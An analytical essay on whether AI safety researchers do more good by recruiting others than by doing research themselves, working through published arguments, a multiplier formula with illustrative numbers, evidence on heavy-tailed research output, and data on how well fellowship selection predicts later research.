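# The multiplier argument: recruiting AI safety researchers instead of doing the research oneself

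## The argument for recruiting and where it came from

According to the multiplier argument, someone who could spend the next year doing good AI safety research would usually do more good by spending it bringing other people into the field. The reasoning is that each recruit contributes a whole career of research, which outweighs the year the recruiter gives up.

AI safety is work on reducing the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. In *AI safety fieldbuilding*, the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) uses the term for both technical and policy work, and counts over a thousand people doing it full time in 2025. Direct research means doing AI safety research oneself, such as testing whether a model deceives its evaluators or studying what governments should require of companies that build models.

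Field-building, which some funders call capacity-building, is work meant to increase the number or quality of people in a field. Fellowships such as MATS train newcomers under experienced researchers. Student groups, like the one at Harvard, run reading groups and retreats. Advisers at 80,000 Hours help graduates and mid-career professionals find jobs that suit them.

The two kinds of work overlap. 80,000 Hours points out that an academic can spend most of the week on research and still train dozens of students. Good research can also attract people by showing that there is something worth doing. The choice is therefore between spending most of a year on research and spending most of it on other people's careers.

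### Bergal's naive case

The argument's current form comes from Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). Bergal works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work. Her team funds field-building and gave away more than $150 million in 2025.

In her thought experiment, someone with a little time to spare can either do direct work or persuade an equally talented friend to do it for the rest of the friend's life. Persuading the friend is probably better, because another person then spends a career on the problem. This raises the recruiter's lifetime impact "by almost a factor of 2". The increase is presumably a little less than double because persuading the friend took some time.

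Bergal calls this the naive case. She writes that whether it holds depends on how good the recruiter's own direct work would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent. Most of her post is about persuasion, for which she has surveys and personal histories. She offers intuitions about the value of the direct work given up, and says she has no rigorous method for comparing it with recruiting.

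The intuitions behind the argument are strong. When Bergal joined the funder in 2021, she split her time evenly between technical safety grants and field-building grants. She later moved entirely to field-building, partly because she judged that team to be several times more impactful, perhaps ten times. Her move is some evidence that she believed strongly in field-building, but she was comparing two kinds of grantmaking, and a researcher deciding how to spend a year faces a different choice. Bergal also thinks the technical opportunities look significantly better now than in 2021.

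Bergal's thought experiment needs more than her two premises. The friend has to be *additional*, meaning that they would have done something else without the conversation. They also have to stay in the field for the rest of their working life and work on something the recruiter considers important. Bergal assumes all three, which is fair for a naive case, but a recruiter talking to an actual friend has to find out whether they are true.

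### Wage's two worlds

Matt Wage had made the same kind of move much more openly fourteen years earlier, in *The haste consideration* (2012), a post on the 80,000 Hours blog. He was writing for effective altruists, people who devote a large part of their lives to doing as much good as they can and try to be strategic about it. The post does not mention AI.

Wage first asks how long it would take a recruiter, working full-time, to convince one person who is at least as effective at improving the world as the recruiter is. He thinks most people could do it in less than two years if they were strategic about it. He then describes two worlds.

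- In world 1, the recruiter does nothing altruistic for two years, and then spends the rest of their life improving the world as much as they can.
- In world 2, the recruiter spends those two years persuading people and wins over one, who is at least as effective as the recruiter and who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. The recruiter then does nothing altruistic ever again. The recruit does at least as much good as the recruiter did in world 1.

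World 2 is at least as good as world 1. The last sentence of the description already contains this result, so there is nothing to measure. Wage says the conclusion holds "by stipulation".

Wage reports that many people still object that world 1 would be better if the recruiter went on to convince ten people, each as good as the recruiter. He replies that the recruit in world 2 is at least as good as the recruiter *at improving the world*, and convincing people is one way to do that. So if the recruiter would have brought in ten people, the recruit will do something at least as valuable.

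The reply works, but it makes the recruit much harder to find. "At least as effective" now has to cover skill at recruiting and everything else the recruiter might have done with their life. A brilliant researcher who could never persuade anybody may not qualify if the recruiter would have persuaded ten people. Broadening the definition makes the deduction safer, but the argument then depends more on the estimate that finding such a person takes two years. Wage gives no data for that estimate.

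The original adds a second condition in a parenthesis, that the recruit would have done nothing altruistic otherwise. For AI safety, this means that the recruit would never have entered the field otherwise. The argument fails without this condition, because if the recruit would have joined anyway, the recruiter contributed nothing in two years of recruiting and then retired.

Neither world contains two years of direct work *now*, since in world 1 the recruiter is idle at the start. If we grant his stipulations, Wage has shown that two years of recruiting are worth at least as much as everything the recruiter would do afterwards. The conclusion that someone should recruit for the next two years instead of doing research also requires that two years of research now be worth less than all the later years together. That is a safe assumption for most careers, but less safe for somebody who expects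 very capable AI within a few years and thinks that research done before then counts for far more than research done after.

Wage drew two lessons. The first is that people should ask of any altruistic activity whether it does more good than influencing others. The second, which gave the post its name, is that since two years spent that well could outweigh the rest of a life, people should count it as a major drawback if a career begins with years of study and nothing altruistic.

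### The same argument with money

Later in 2012 the philosopher William MacAskill applied the idea to donations and used the word "multiplier" for it. In *Giving what we can, 80,000 hours, and meta-charity* (MacAskill, 2012), he asked for support for two organisations he had co-founded, 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. He claimed that a dollar given to either organisation would move significantly more than a dollar's worth of resources to good causes. For 80,000 Hours, those resources included people's working lives, and the causes included reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

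According to MacAskill, Giving What We Can's volunteers had put in time worth $170,000, while its members had donated $1.7 million and pledged another $68 million. That is $10 donated and $400 pledged for each dollar of time. The estimates fell to $8 and $130 after MacAskill allowed for money that people would have given anyway, members who would drop out, and donations that would not go to the very best charities.

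The corrections cut the figure for donations already made by a fifth and the figure for pledges by about two thirds. Recruiting researchers seems much more like the pledges, because when a recruit decides to enter AI safety, nearly all of the benefit depends on work they have not yet done.

MacAskill also listed reasons a reader might stay unconvinced. Future benefits may be worth much less than present ones, and more direct ways of doing good might be better. He also asked why so few people had set up organisations like these if the idea was so good.

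### Recruiting beside research and recruiting instead of it

80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism* (2020) contains perhaps the purest version of the argument. In its example, someone who pledges 10% of their income to effective charities and persuades a friend to do the same does "probably about twice as much" good as someone who only makes the pledge.

This is hard to argue with, because the second person can talk to a friend without donating any less. A researcher who recruits does lose research time, but the loss is tiny if the recruiting consists of a conversation or a talk. We can call this recruiting *beside* research. Bergal's thought experiment, with its "little time", is an example.

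The same 80,000 Hours profile explains that the founders started the organisation to help hundreds of other people into the careers they thought would do the most good, rather than take such careers themselves, and so achieve hundreds of times as much. This is recruiting *instead of* doing the work, which changes the calculation. Suppose that the recruiter's own lifetime of research counts as 1, and that every recruit is just as good and would not have come otherwise.

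| Recruits | Total research, recruiting beside research | Total research, recruiting instead of research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | almost 2 | 1 |
| 2 | almost 3 | 2 |

A researcher who recruits one person through a conversation nearly doubles their impact, because they can keep doing their own research. Someone who makes recruiting a career needs two recruits to double theirs, because the first only replaces the research they would have done. People often confuse these two claims. The 80,000 Hours profile does so when it concludes that, whatever the best actions are, mobilising more people to take them is always more effective still. That is about right if the mobiliser also takes the action, but otherwise it depends on how many people they mobilise.

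80,000 Hours is more careful elsewhere. *In which career can you make the biggest contribution?* says that people can be multipliers in any job or do it full time, but that somebody eventually has to do the actual work. Some recruiting efforts produce less than one extra year of work for each year put in. The organisation would be excited to see perhaps 10–20% of its readers take this route.

Wage's argument lies between the two cases, and an invented example shows how it connects with Bergal's. A researcher has forty working years left and could spend them all on research. In Wage's world 2, the researcher instead spends two years finding a recruit and then stops, so the total is the recruit's thirty-eight years of research. Stopping only simplifies the comparison, and nobody is proposing it. If the recruiter goes back to research after the two years, the total is seventy-six years, or 1.9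 times the original forty. If recruiting took a few afternoons instead of two years, the ratio would be closer to Bergal's factor of two.

To break even, an hour of recruiting has to achieve as much when it is done on the side as when it is a full-time job. Suppose, again for illustration, that a career contains 9,200 working days. A researcher who gives up one of them for a talk breaks even if the talk has a 1 in 9,200 chance of producing one full and equally good career. A full-time recruiter needs the same return on an average day. But the part-time recruiter can stick to easy recruits, such as a close friend or a room that someone else has filled, and then go back to research, while the full-time recruiter has to keep finding new people. Ryan Carey (2021) describes this pattern in *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, where he reports that recruiting his best friends seemed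 to achieve much more than his own direct work, and that his later efforts seemed to achieve less.

So a good case for recruiting alongside research does not automatically justify recruiting instead of it. Bergal's post covers both. She notes that much successful field-building began as side projects, including MATS, which full-time Stanford students started. She also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, who wants working researchers to spend more of their time on field-building. But her main advice is about whole careers. She thinks many people now taking research and policy jobs should found or join field-building organisations. The thought experiment about the friend is not enough to support that advice, which also needs evidence about what full-time recruiters produce.

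80,000 Hours' *Effective altruism fieldbuilding* says that one extra staff member at an organisation in the effective altruism movement often brings in "several additional people each year". For AI safety, 80,000 Hours gives the example of BlueDot Impact, a team of seven that runs introductory courses. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. If the courses made each of those 1,000 only about 10% more likely to join, they would account for nearly 100 careers, or roughly fourteen per staff member.

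Fourteen careers for at most five years of one person's work would be an extraordinary return. However, the 10% is a supposition that 80,000 Hours chose because it sounds modest, and the number of careers scales with it. The example also counts careers without comparing the recruits' work with what BlueDot's staff would have done themselves. The people making the case are not neutral either, since Bergal funds field-building for a living and 80,000 Hours is both a field-building organisation and one of her team's grantees. They are worth listening to because they know the programmes better than almost anyone, but their numbers still need checking.

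### The premises

The argument has six premises. Some matter much more to a person who would give up research altogether to recruit others than to one who would give up an afternoon.

1. The recruit's research is about as good as the recruiter's would have been. Wage and Bergal both assume this outright. If the recruit is half as good, a full-time recruiter needs two of them just to break even.

2. The recruit would not have entered the field otherwise. This is often a matter of degree. Someone who would have arrived two years later anyway adds something like two years of research, which is a good deal less than a career.

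3. The recruit works on what the recruiter hoped for. When 80,000 Hours looked at 26 of its early members, 34% planned to donate to reducing existential risk and 61% to fighting global poverty, so a recruiter who cared only about the former would have got about a third of what the headcount suggested.

4. The recruit becomes productive soon enough and stays long enough. Bergal's friend starts at once and never leaves. Training takes time, some people quit, and research that comes late may be worth less than research now.

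5. Recruits bring in further recruits. Bergal's version can do without this premise, and onward recruitment would simply be a bonus. Wage's cannot always do so: if the recruiter would have gone on to recruit ten people, the recruit has to match that or do something equally valuable.

6. The research that the recruiter gives up is worth less than the research that the recruits add. For somebody who gives one talk a year this is close to trivial. For somebody who leaves research for good it may be the hardest of the six to judge, because it means estimating the value of work that nobody will ever do.

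## Writing the argument as arithmetic

The premises are easier to test once each has a number. The multiplier, M, is the amount of research that one year of recruiting causes, divided by the amount the recruiter would have done in that year. Recruiting does more good than research if M is above one, and less if M is below one.

The formula is

M = k × c × q × g × L

where

- k is the number of people who enter the field per year of full-time recruiting;
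- c is the share of their entry that the recruiter caused, so c = 1 if they would never have come otherwise and c = 0 if they would have come just the same;
- q is the value of a year of their research, relative to a year of the recruiter's;
- g is the share of their work that the recruiter would value;
- L is the number of years they work, counting later years for less if later research is worth less.

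The research the recruiter gives up has no letter because it is the unit of measurement. A brilliant researcher who takes up recruiting will have a low q, since few recruits will match them. Recruits who recruit others would add another factor, which this version leaves out.

The co-directors of EA Germany, a national effective altruism organisation, published a similar formula in *A BOTEC model for comparing impact estimations in community* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation). They multiply the number of people at an event by their average potential for impact, and then by how much the event raises their chance of reaching it. This is another way to estimate k × c. A talk that makes each of 100 listeners one percentage point likelier to enter the field produces one extra career in expectation, and so does a course with ten entrants who each owe a tenth of their decision to it.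 The co-directors thought their model needed more work before anyone used it. They also built it to compare events with one another, and it ignores what the organiser could have done instead.

### A naive case and a cautious one

Wage's guess of one recruit in two years gives k = 0.5. Suppose that the recruit would never have come otherwise, is as good as the recruiter, and does thirty years of work that the recruiter values fully. With no discounting,

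M = 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 30 = 15.

So a year of recruiting is worth fifteen years of research. Bergal's "factor of 2" is much smaller, but she was comparing whole lifetimes, while M measures only what a person gets for one year.

Now suppose that the recruiter caused only 30% of the recruit's entry (c = 0.3), that the recruit is half as productive (q = 0.5), and that 80% of the work is of the kind the recruiter wanted (g = 0.8). The recruit needs two years to get started and then stays for eight. Research also loses value at a continuous discount rate of 0.2 a year, which means that each year of delay costs about 18%. Adding up the discounted value of the recruit's time from year 2 to year 10 gives

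L = (e^(−0.2 × 2) − e^(−0.2 × 10)) / 0.2 ≈ 2.7

and therefore

M = 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 2.7 ≈ 0.16.

This recruiter gives up a year of research and gets back about two months' worth.

These inputs are illustrations, and some people would set c lower. 80,000 Hours supposed 10% for BlueDot's alumni. According to *A BOTEC model for comparing impact estimations in community*, the groups team at the Centre for Effective Altruism tried the same figure in a 2022 presentation.

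The table applies the changes one after another.

| Change | M after the change |
|---|---|
| Naive case | 15 |
| The recruiter caused 30% of the entry | 4.5 |
| The recruit is half as productive | 2.3 |
| 80% of the work is what the recruiter wanted | 1.8 |
| The recruit stays eight years instead of thirty | 0.48 |
| Two-year delay, and discounting at 0.2 a year | 0.16 |

No single factor would have overturned the naive case. If only c changes, M is still 4.5, and if only q changes, it is 7.5. Even the cautious value of L leaves M at 1.3 if the other factors keep their naive values. But the discounts multiply, and together they make M more than ninety times smaller.

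At a discount rate of 0.2 a year, L can never exceed 5, even for somebody who starts today and never retires. Anyone who accepts that rate must therefore cut the figure for Wage's recruiter from 15 to at most 2.5, before considering anything about the recruit.

### More recruits, or less time

On the cautious assumptions, each entrant is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 2.7, or about 0.32 years of the recruiter's own research. The recruiter needs about 3.1 entrants a year to break even, but Wage's recruiter finds 0.5. With every other input unchanged, an organiser whose programme brings in eight entrants for each year of their work has an M of about 2.6.

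A small effort can also pass the test. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours helping a friend move into AI safety, with a 5% chance of success. Twenty hours is a hundredth of a 2,000-hour working year, so this is a rate of five entrants per year for those hours only, and M is about 1.6. Those 20 hours lead, on average, to about 32 hours' worth of research. The researcher would break even at a 3.1% chance of success.

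BlueDot's headcount allows a rough check. Nearly 1,000 alumni in full-time roles, divided by seven staff and five years, is about 29 entrants per staff year. With the assumed c of 0.1 and the cautious values for everything else, M is about 3. In a footnote, 80,000 Hours admits that the true figure is more complicated. Some alumni will find jobs later, which would raise it, but others will leave the field, and course facilitators who are not on the staff did some of the work. If those facilitators put in as many hours as the staff, and would otherwise have spent them on equally good research, M falls to about 1.5.

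A programme can also take up a lot of other people's time, which is easy to overlook. The loss is clearest when the helpers are researchers themselves. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reports that 95% of the mentors surveyed would have taken time for an additional scholar from their own projects. Suppose that our organiser's eight entrants together use up half a year of mentors' research time, and that the mentors are as good at research as the organiser. The programme then takes 1.5 years of research time instead of one, and M falls from 2.6 to 1.7. The mentors get some of this back, because scholars help with their research.

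### Stacking cautious guesses

A sceptic can make M as small as they like by adding more discounts that each sound reasonable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, called this the "Multiple-Stage Fallacy" in a 2016 Facebook post.

His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to pass and assigned a 50% chance to each. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but his chance on prediction markets was 74%.

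Yudkowsky identifies three mistakes behind such estimates. People forget to estimate the probability of each stage given success at all the earlier ones. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. And they prefer middling probabilities, so any outcome looks unlikely if it is split into enough stages.

All three can distort M. A recruit may be better than the recruiter, but a cautious estimator will rarely write q = 1.5. A listener who never enters the field may still donate to it, and the formula omits those donations. Adding a factor of one half for each of three more worries would cut the programme organiser's figure from 2.6 to 0.3.

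Jeff Kaufman's *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) defends the method. Yudkowsky had criticized Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, and Kaufman replies that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier steps. He agrees that people can mislead themselves this way, but says businesses very commonly use the same technique on conversion funnels, to estimate what share of people will get through every step from first contact to purchase. He says it works much better there than guessing the overall rate directly.

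Kaufman seems right about the method, since recruiting is a kind of funnel. But although a recruiter can count entrants, just as a business can count how many people reach each step, nobody can measure the share of an entry that the recruiter caused, so a bad guess about c may go uncorrected for years.

### When the factors move together

Yudkowsky's point about conditional estimates matters most for c and q. The strongest recruits may be the most likely to enter the field anyway. If so, q should be the average quality of the people who would not have entered without the recruiter, rather than of everyone who enters.

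A reader called Tess raised a related problem in a comment on *A BOTEC model for comparing impact estimations in community*. In Tess's example, a fundraiser reaches 90 students, who would give $10 each, and 10 parents, who would give $100 each. It raises the likelihood of giving by 0.8 for students and 0.4 for parents. An organiser who treats all 100 people as typical students expects 100 × $10 × 0.8 = $800. The correct figure is $720 from the students plus $400 from the parents, or $1,120.

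Using true averages instead of a typical student also gives the wrong answer. The average gift is $19 and the average rise in likelihood is 0.76, which gives 100 × $19 × 0.76 = $1,444. The estimate is now too high, because the people with the most to give are the hardest to persuade. Multiplying two averages gives the right answer only if the two quantities are uncorrelated.

The same thing can happen with recruits. Suppose that two in every ten of our organiser's entrants are strong researchers, with q = 1.7, and the other eight are weaker, with q = 0.2. The average q is still 0.5. The average c is also still 0.3 in each row below, and only its distribution changes.

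| Who the organiser influences | c for the strong | c for the others | Average of c × q | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the weaker recruits | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 1.5 |
| Everyone equally | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 2.6 |
| Mostly the strong recruits | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.27 | 4.6 |

Two organisers could have the same averages for both factors even though one did three times as much good as the other. If the strong researchers would all have entered the field anyway, M would be barely above one.

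It is not obvious which row is closest to the truth. When MATS asked its scholars what they would have done that winter without the programme, 24% chose independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% chose it with one. (Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend.) Some scholars were therefore already heading into the field, but Rocket and colleagues do not report whether these were the strongest. However, 80,000 Hours notes that the most capable people often have good alternatives and may be easier to discourage, which would make a skilled recruiter matter more for them.

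Tess's remedy is to split participants into groups, do the multiplication for each group, and add up the results. The recruiter then only has to guess c and q separately for strong and weak recruits, which is probably easier than guessing one average for a very mixed set.

### The average recruit and the next one

Even a correct average can mislead someone deciding what to do next, because their decision affects the next recruit, who may be quite unlike the average one.

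MATS accepted 63 of 429 applicants in the winter of 2023–24. Rocket and colleagues believe that most of the programme's expected impact comes from the most promising applicants. If they are right, the average scholar is worth much more than the last one admitted. The programme had cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which let it take about 18 more scholars on the same budget. To judge that decision, we need the value of those extra places, which the average over all 63 scholars would probably overstate.

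The last scholars admitted may still be very good, since the retrospective describes even the marginal rejected applicants as "generally quite talented". The programme used the same marginal reasoning to divide places among mentors. An experienced mentor might get four scholars before a less experienced one got any, but a new mentor's first scholar might be worth more than an experienced mentor's eighth.

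In the invented cohort above, an eleventh entrant who resembled the weaker eight would have a q of 0.2 instead of 0.5. How much this matters depends on c. If the organiser influences everyone equally, the next recruit adds only 40% as much to M as the average one. If the organiser mostly influences the weaker recruits, the figure is nearly 80%, because the strong ones add little to M.

The distinction applies to recruiters too. Suppose four organisers run a programme with 32 entrants a year, or eight each. A prospective fifth organiser's k is the number of entrants they would add each year, not the average of eight. If the programme would grow to 36 entrants, their k is 4 and, on the cautious inputs, their M is about 1.3. If it would grow only to 34, their M is about 0.6 and they should stay in research, even though the programme as a whole is well worth running.

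Growth can also make each organiser more productive. 80,000 Hours' *Stop assuming ‘declining returns’ in small charities* argues that organisations with just a few people will often do much better as they grow, and rejects the common belief that a fifth employee must achieve less than the fourth. If a fifth organiser took the programme from 32 entrants to 42, their k would be 10 and their M about 3.2. All these figures assume that the post would otherwise stay empty. If the programme would have hired somebody nearly as good, the fifth organiser's k could be close to zero.

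## Whether the recruit is as good a researcher as the recruiter

In Bergal's example, the friend is as talented as the person who persuades them, and in Wage's, the recruit is at least as effective as the recruiter. An average researcher should have little trouble finding such people, but a very good one will struggle, because research output varies so much that most recruits will produce far less than a leading researcher.

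### How uneven research output is

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up much of the total. Scientific output is heavy-tailed, unlike height, where nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades*, followed 152,043 Polish scientists from 1992 to 2021 and ranked them within each discipline by articles published, giving more weight to articles in prestigious journals. The top 1% produced about 10% of the national output, and the top 10% produced almost half. These shares hardly changed in thirty years.

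In *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), Daniel and Todd reviewed the wider literature with recruiting and hiring in mind. Their main source on science is Roberta Sinatra and colleagues' 2016 study of 2,887 physicists with long careers. In the model fitted to those physicists, the most-cited 1% receive about 7% of all citations, and the most prolific 1% write 4% of all papers.

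Daniel and Todd remark that 4% is close to the 3.7% they give for jobs such as cook. That comparison looks wrong, because in another of their tables even the best cook in ten thousand produces only 2.2 times as much as the median, so the top 1% of cooks can produce only about 2% of the total. The gap between science and ordinary work is therefore probably wider than they suggest, though they do warn readers to check any figure they plan to rely on.

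### How many average recruits replace a strong researcher

A log-normal distribution is one in which the logarithm of the quantity follows the ordinary bell curve. It tends to arise when many independent factors multiply together, as skill, effort and judgement might in research. Its spread is σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. Suppose, as an illustration, that σ = 1 for AI safety researchers, and count the median researcher's output as 1. Then

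mean = e^(1/2) ≈ 1.65

95th percentile = e^1.645 ≈ 5.2

A researcher at the 95th percentile therefore produces 5.2 times as much as the median researcher and 3.1 times as much as the mean. If recruits are a random draw from the same distribution, q averages 1/3.1, or 0.32, and this researcher needs about three recruits to replace their own work.

The mean recruit is the right comparison because the recruiter wants to maximize total research, and the expected total is the number of recruits times the mean. Somebody who compared themselves with the median recruit would think they needed five recruits, because the median leaves out how much the exceptional ones add.

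The typical recruit will still look disappointing, since about 69% of people in this distribution fall below the mean. A recruiter who finds exactly three people will match their own output only about one time in three, though occasionally one of the three will far outdo the recruiter. A programme with hundreds of entrants can count on results near the average, but three recruits in a lifetime are too few for that.

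The number of average recruits needed to match the recruiter's own research depends heavily on how good a researcher the recruiter is. With σ = 1, it is 0.6 for a median researcher, 1.4 for one at the 80th percentile and 6.2 for one at the 99th. The organiser with eight entrants a year had a multiplier of 2.6 on the cautious inputs with q = 0.5. If that organiser would have been a researcher at the 95th percentile, M falls to 1.6. At the 99th percentile, M is 0.8, so the organiser should stay in research.

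The choice of σ has a limited effect at the 95th percentile. The ratio of the 95th percentile to the mean is e^(1.645σ − σ²/2), which peaks at 3.9 and then falls as σ increases, because a heavier tail also raises the mean. So on any log-normal distribution, a researcher at the 95th percentile needs at most about four average recruits to match their own work. At the 99th percentile the limit is 15, which is much less reassuring for the very best researchers.

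The same tail also helps recruiters, because a recruit may be better than they are. In the example, a random recruit has a 1 in 20 chance of outproducing the researcher at the 95th percentile, and those who succeed average 1.65 times that researcher's output. These recruits account for about a quarter of everything the recruits produce, so a recruiter who ignores the chance of finding someone better leaves out about a quarter of the expected value.

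### How much of the gap is luck

Lottery winnings are very heavy-tailed, although every ticket was equally good beforehand. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the review, uses this example to distinguish past output from predictable future output. The recruiter is giving up future research. If luck helped put them at the 95th percentile, their next ten years will probably be less exceptional than their last ten, and fewer recruits will be needed to match what they would have produced.

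Sinatra and colleagues tried to separate ability from luck. They model a paper's citations as Q × p, where Q is a fixed ability factor for each scientist and p is luck, which varies from paper to paper. Both are log-normally distributed. Luck explains most of the variation between individual papers but averages out over a long career. For each measure, the table uses the σ that fits the quantiles Daniel and Todd report.

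| Measure | σ | Share of the top 1% | Average recruits needed at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability factor Q | 0.46 | 3.1% | 1.9 |
| Papers over a career | 0.57 | 4.0% | 2.2 |
| Citations over a career | 0.87 | 7.2% | 2.9 |
| The worked example | 1 | 9.2% | 3.1 |

In this model, ability varies much less between scientists than citations do. But Q measures only how well each paper does, and some scientists also reliably write more papers than others, so 1.9 is too low for someone who is both good and prolific. The true figure for career scientists is probably between two and three.

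One famous paper is weak evidence that a researcher belongs at the 95th percentile, and a run of good ones is much stronger evidence. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, found that Irish researchers with more than one paper in the most-cited tenth of their fields in a single year tended to keep producing such papers. But Kwiek and Roszka cite one study in which 66% of top French physicists remained top performers over twelve years, and another in which only 35% of top Italian scientists did so over ten.

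Ability may also vary over a career. According to *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), scientists have short periods in which their work does unusually well, and Daniel and Todd note that these can begin at any point. A researcher who stops to recruit during such a period gives up more than their usual output.

Citations also exaggerate differences in the value of the work. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) describes a study of 4,532 pairs of identical papers published in two different journals. The copy in the higher-impact journal received twice as many citations. In the same paper, the advantage of the top tenth of Polish scientists appears almost exclusively in the most prestigious journals. Talent could explain this, but so could early success, which brings visibility and resources that lead to more success.

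One commenter on *How much does performance differ between people*, the forum post that presented the review, argued that the second-best person's work is probably not much worse than the best person's, and that the best person will use it anyway. If so, a recruit with a tenth of the recruiter's citations may do much more than a tenth as much good.

On the other hand, Daniel and Todd find that output tends to be more unequal in groups that are already highly selected, as AI safety researchers are. Among scientists who had published in *Nature* and had roughly above-average citations there, the top 1% held 26% of the citations. But more unequal output does not necessarily mean that a strong researcher needs more recruits to match their own output. Under a power law that fits the *Nature* figure, someone at the 95th percentile needs only about 2.4 average recruits, because a few extraordinary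 people raise the mean so much.

This suggests that matching a researcher near the 95th percentile takes about three average recruits, perhaps slightly fewer. But the evidence comes mostly from physics and from citations, and nobody has measured the distribution of useful AI safety research.

### Keen recruits and able ones

The calculation so far treats recruits as a random draw from the researchers in the field. But recruiters choose whom to spend time on, and they may choose the wrong people.

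Student groups are the obvious worry. An organiser can easily see which members are engaged, because they come to every session, do the reading and offer to run the next course. Research ability is harder to judge, especially for an organiser who is also a student, and different jobs need different abilities. A group that measures its success by how many engaged members it has will probably get better at producing them, whether or not they are good at research.

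Engagement could even be negatively correlated with ability. A student who questions the arguments takes longer to persuade than one who wants a purpose and likes the first one offered. If the organisers don't address the criticisms, the sceptical student may not come back. Busy and ambitious students may also have no time for a long application to a programme they know little about. The group could lose many of the people with the highest q without finding out, since those who leave after one meeting rarely explain why.

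*Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* describes how Yale's effective altruism group interviewed and scored applicants for an introductory course, then compared the scores with what participants went on to do. The group ranked becoming its president as the best outcome, followed by joining its executive, and also counted facilitating the course. None of these outcomes is strong evidence that someone can do research.

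The scores did not even predict engagement. Some people who had barely got in became extremely involved, and the organisers advised other groups not to be selective if they had room for everyone. One commenter suggested scoring applicants on how good it would be if they got involved, which is much closer to q. An organiser doubted that they would be good at predicting that either.

Yale's data can't settle much because the group interviewed only 22 to 40 people per cohort. For spring 2020, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation ran from −0.67 to 0.66, so the interview could be useless or quite good. The data also include no measure of ability, so the claim that student groups put off the most capable students is plausible but not supported by data.

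### Whether selective fellowships can spot ability

Supporters of field-building can reply that student groups are only the first step. Fellowships such as MATS select for ability later on, and *Applying to MATS* lists reference checks, coding tests, work tests and interviews among the hurdles. If this selection works, a keen student with little talent for research takes up some of the organiser's time but seldom enters the field, so the main damage is to k. The reply depends on how well the selectors recognise talent.

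The most direct evidence comes from an analysis of selection at MATS (2026). It has no named author and was published outside the programme's main website, but it uses internal application records and mentors' ratings from several cohorts. For its summer 2026 cohort, MATS had about 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers. A language model screened and scored the applications, then individual mentors or research streams ranked the applicants who passed.

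Of the selection measures, the coding test most clearly failed to identify good researchers. In three earlier cohorts, applicants with high scores were considerably more likely to get in, but fellows' scores had almost no relation to how mentors later rated them. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, and recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

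The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings better. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines test scores, education, experience and, where they existed, reviewers' scores, which together explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in the ratings in the three cohorts. Its summary puts the ceiling at about 25%, which does not quite match its table. It concludes that selectors can hope to identify people unlikely to succeed, but that ranking applicants within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

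Mentors' ratings are only a stand-in for research, and they seem to reflect one overall impression more than separate judgements of skill, execution and knowledge. Later publications are a second test. In MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a model based on the applications had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78. Given one fellow who later published and one who did not, the model scores the first higher about three times in four, compared with one in two by chance. The strongest predictor in the two most recent cohorts was the reviewers' score for previous publications.

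These results probably overstate the model's accuracy, because MATS tested it on the same people it had used to fit it, in cohorts of 21 to 87 fellows. Publication is also a weak measure of whether research was useful. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports that reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans during the programme had correlations between −0.03 and 0.08 with later publication, though one might expect these scores to predict more than an application form does.

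Selection may work better than these figures suggest, because mentors rated only the people who got in, all of whom had fairly strong applications (a problem called range restriction). Similarly, height hardly predicts which professional basketball players are best, but a team that ignored height when recruiting would choose worse players. The coding test could still be useful for rejecting people who cannot code at all.

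Research on grants has the same problem. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study of 6,873 heart, lung and blood grants in the United States. Panel rankings barely predicted which projects would lead to a highly cited paper (an AUC of 0.52), but the study covered only funded grants. Wang avoids this restriction by using 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Choosing those with the highest average review scores produced more citations than choosing by lottery, so the scores were informative even for rejected papers.

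A Canadian programme that rates inventions offers a similar test, because many inventors go ahead despite a bad rating. A commenter on *How much does performance differ between people* reports that 55% of the inventions with the highest rating succeeded commercially, and none of those with the lowest did.

Early promise can be visible in research too. Daniel and Todd cite a study from mathematics in which each extra point (out of 42) at the International Mathematical Olympiad was associated with 4.5% more citations later, so ten extra points would correspond to about 55% more. Most applicants have no record of that kind, and *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes forecasts of impact from early-career citation records as almost worthless.

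Even noisy selection can be very valuable when output is heavy-tailed. Suppose that a fellowship takes the top 5% of its applicants, and that its scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of their later output, and so explain 25% of its variance. With σ = 1, the average fellow will produce 2.5 times as much as the average applicant. For our researcher at the 95th percentile, this raises q from 0.32 to 0.80. If the correlation is only 0.2, q is still 0.47.

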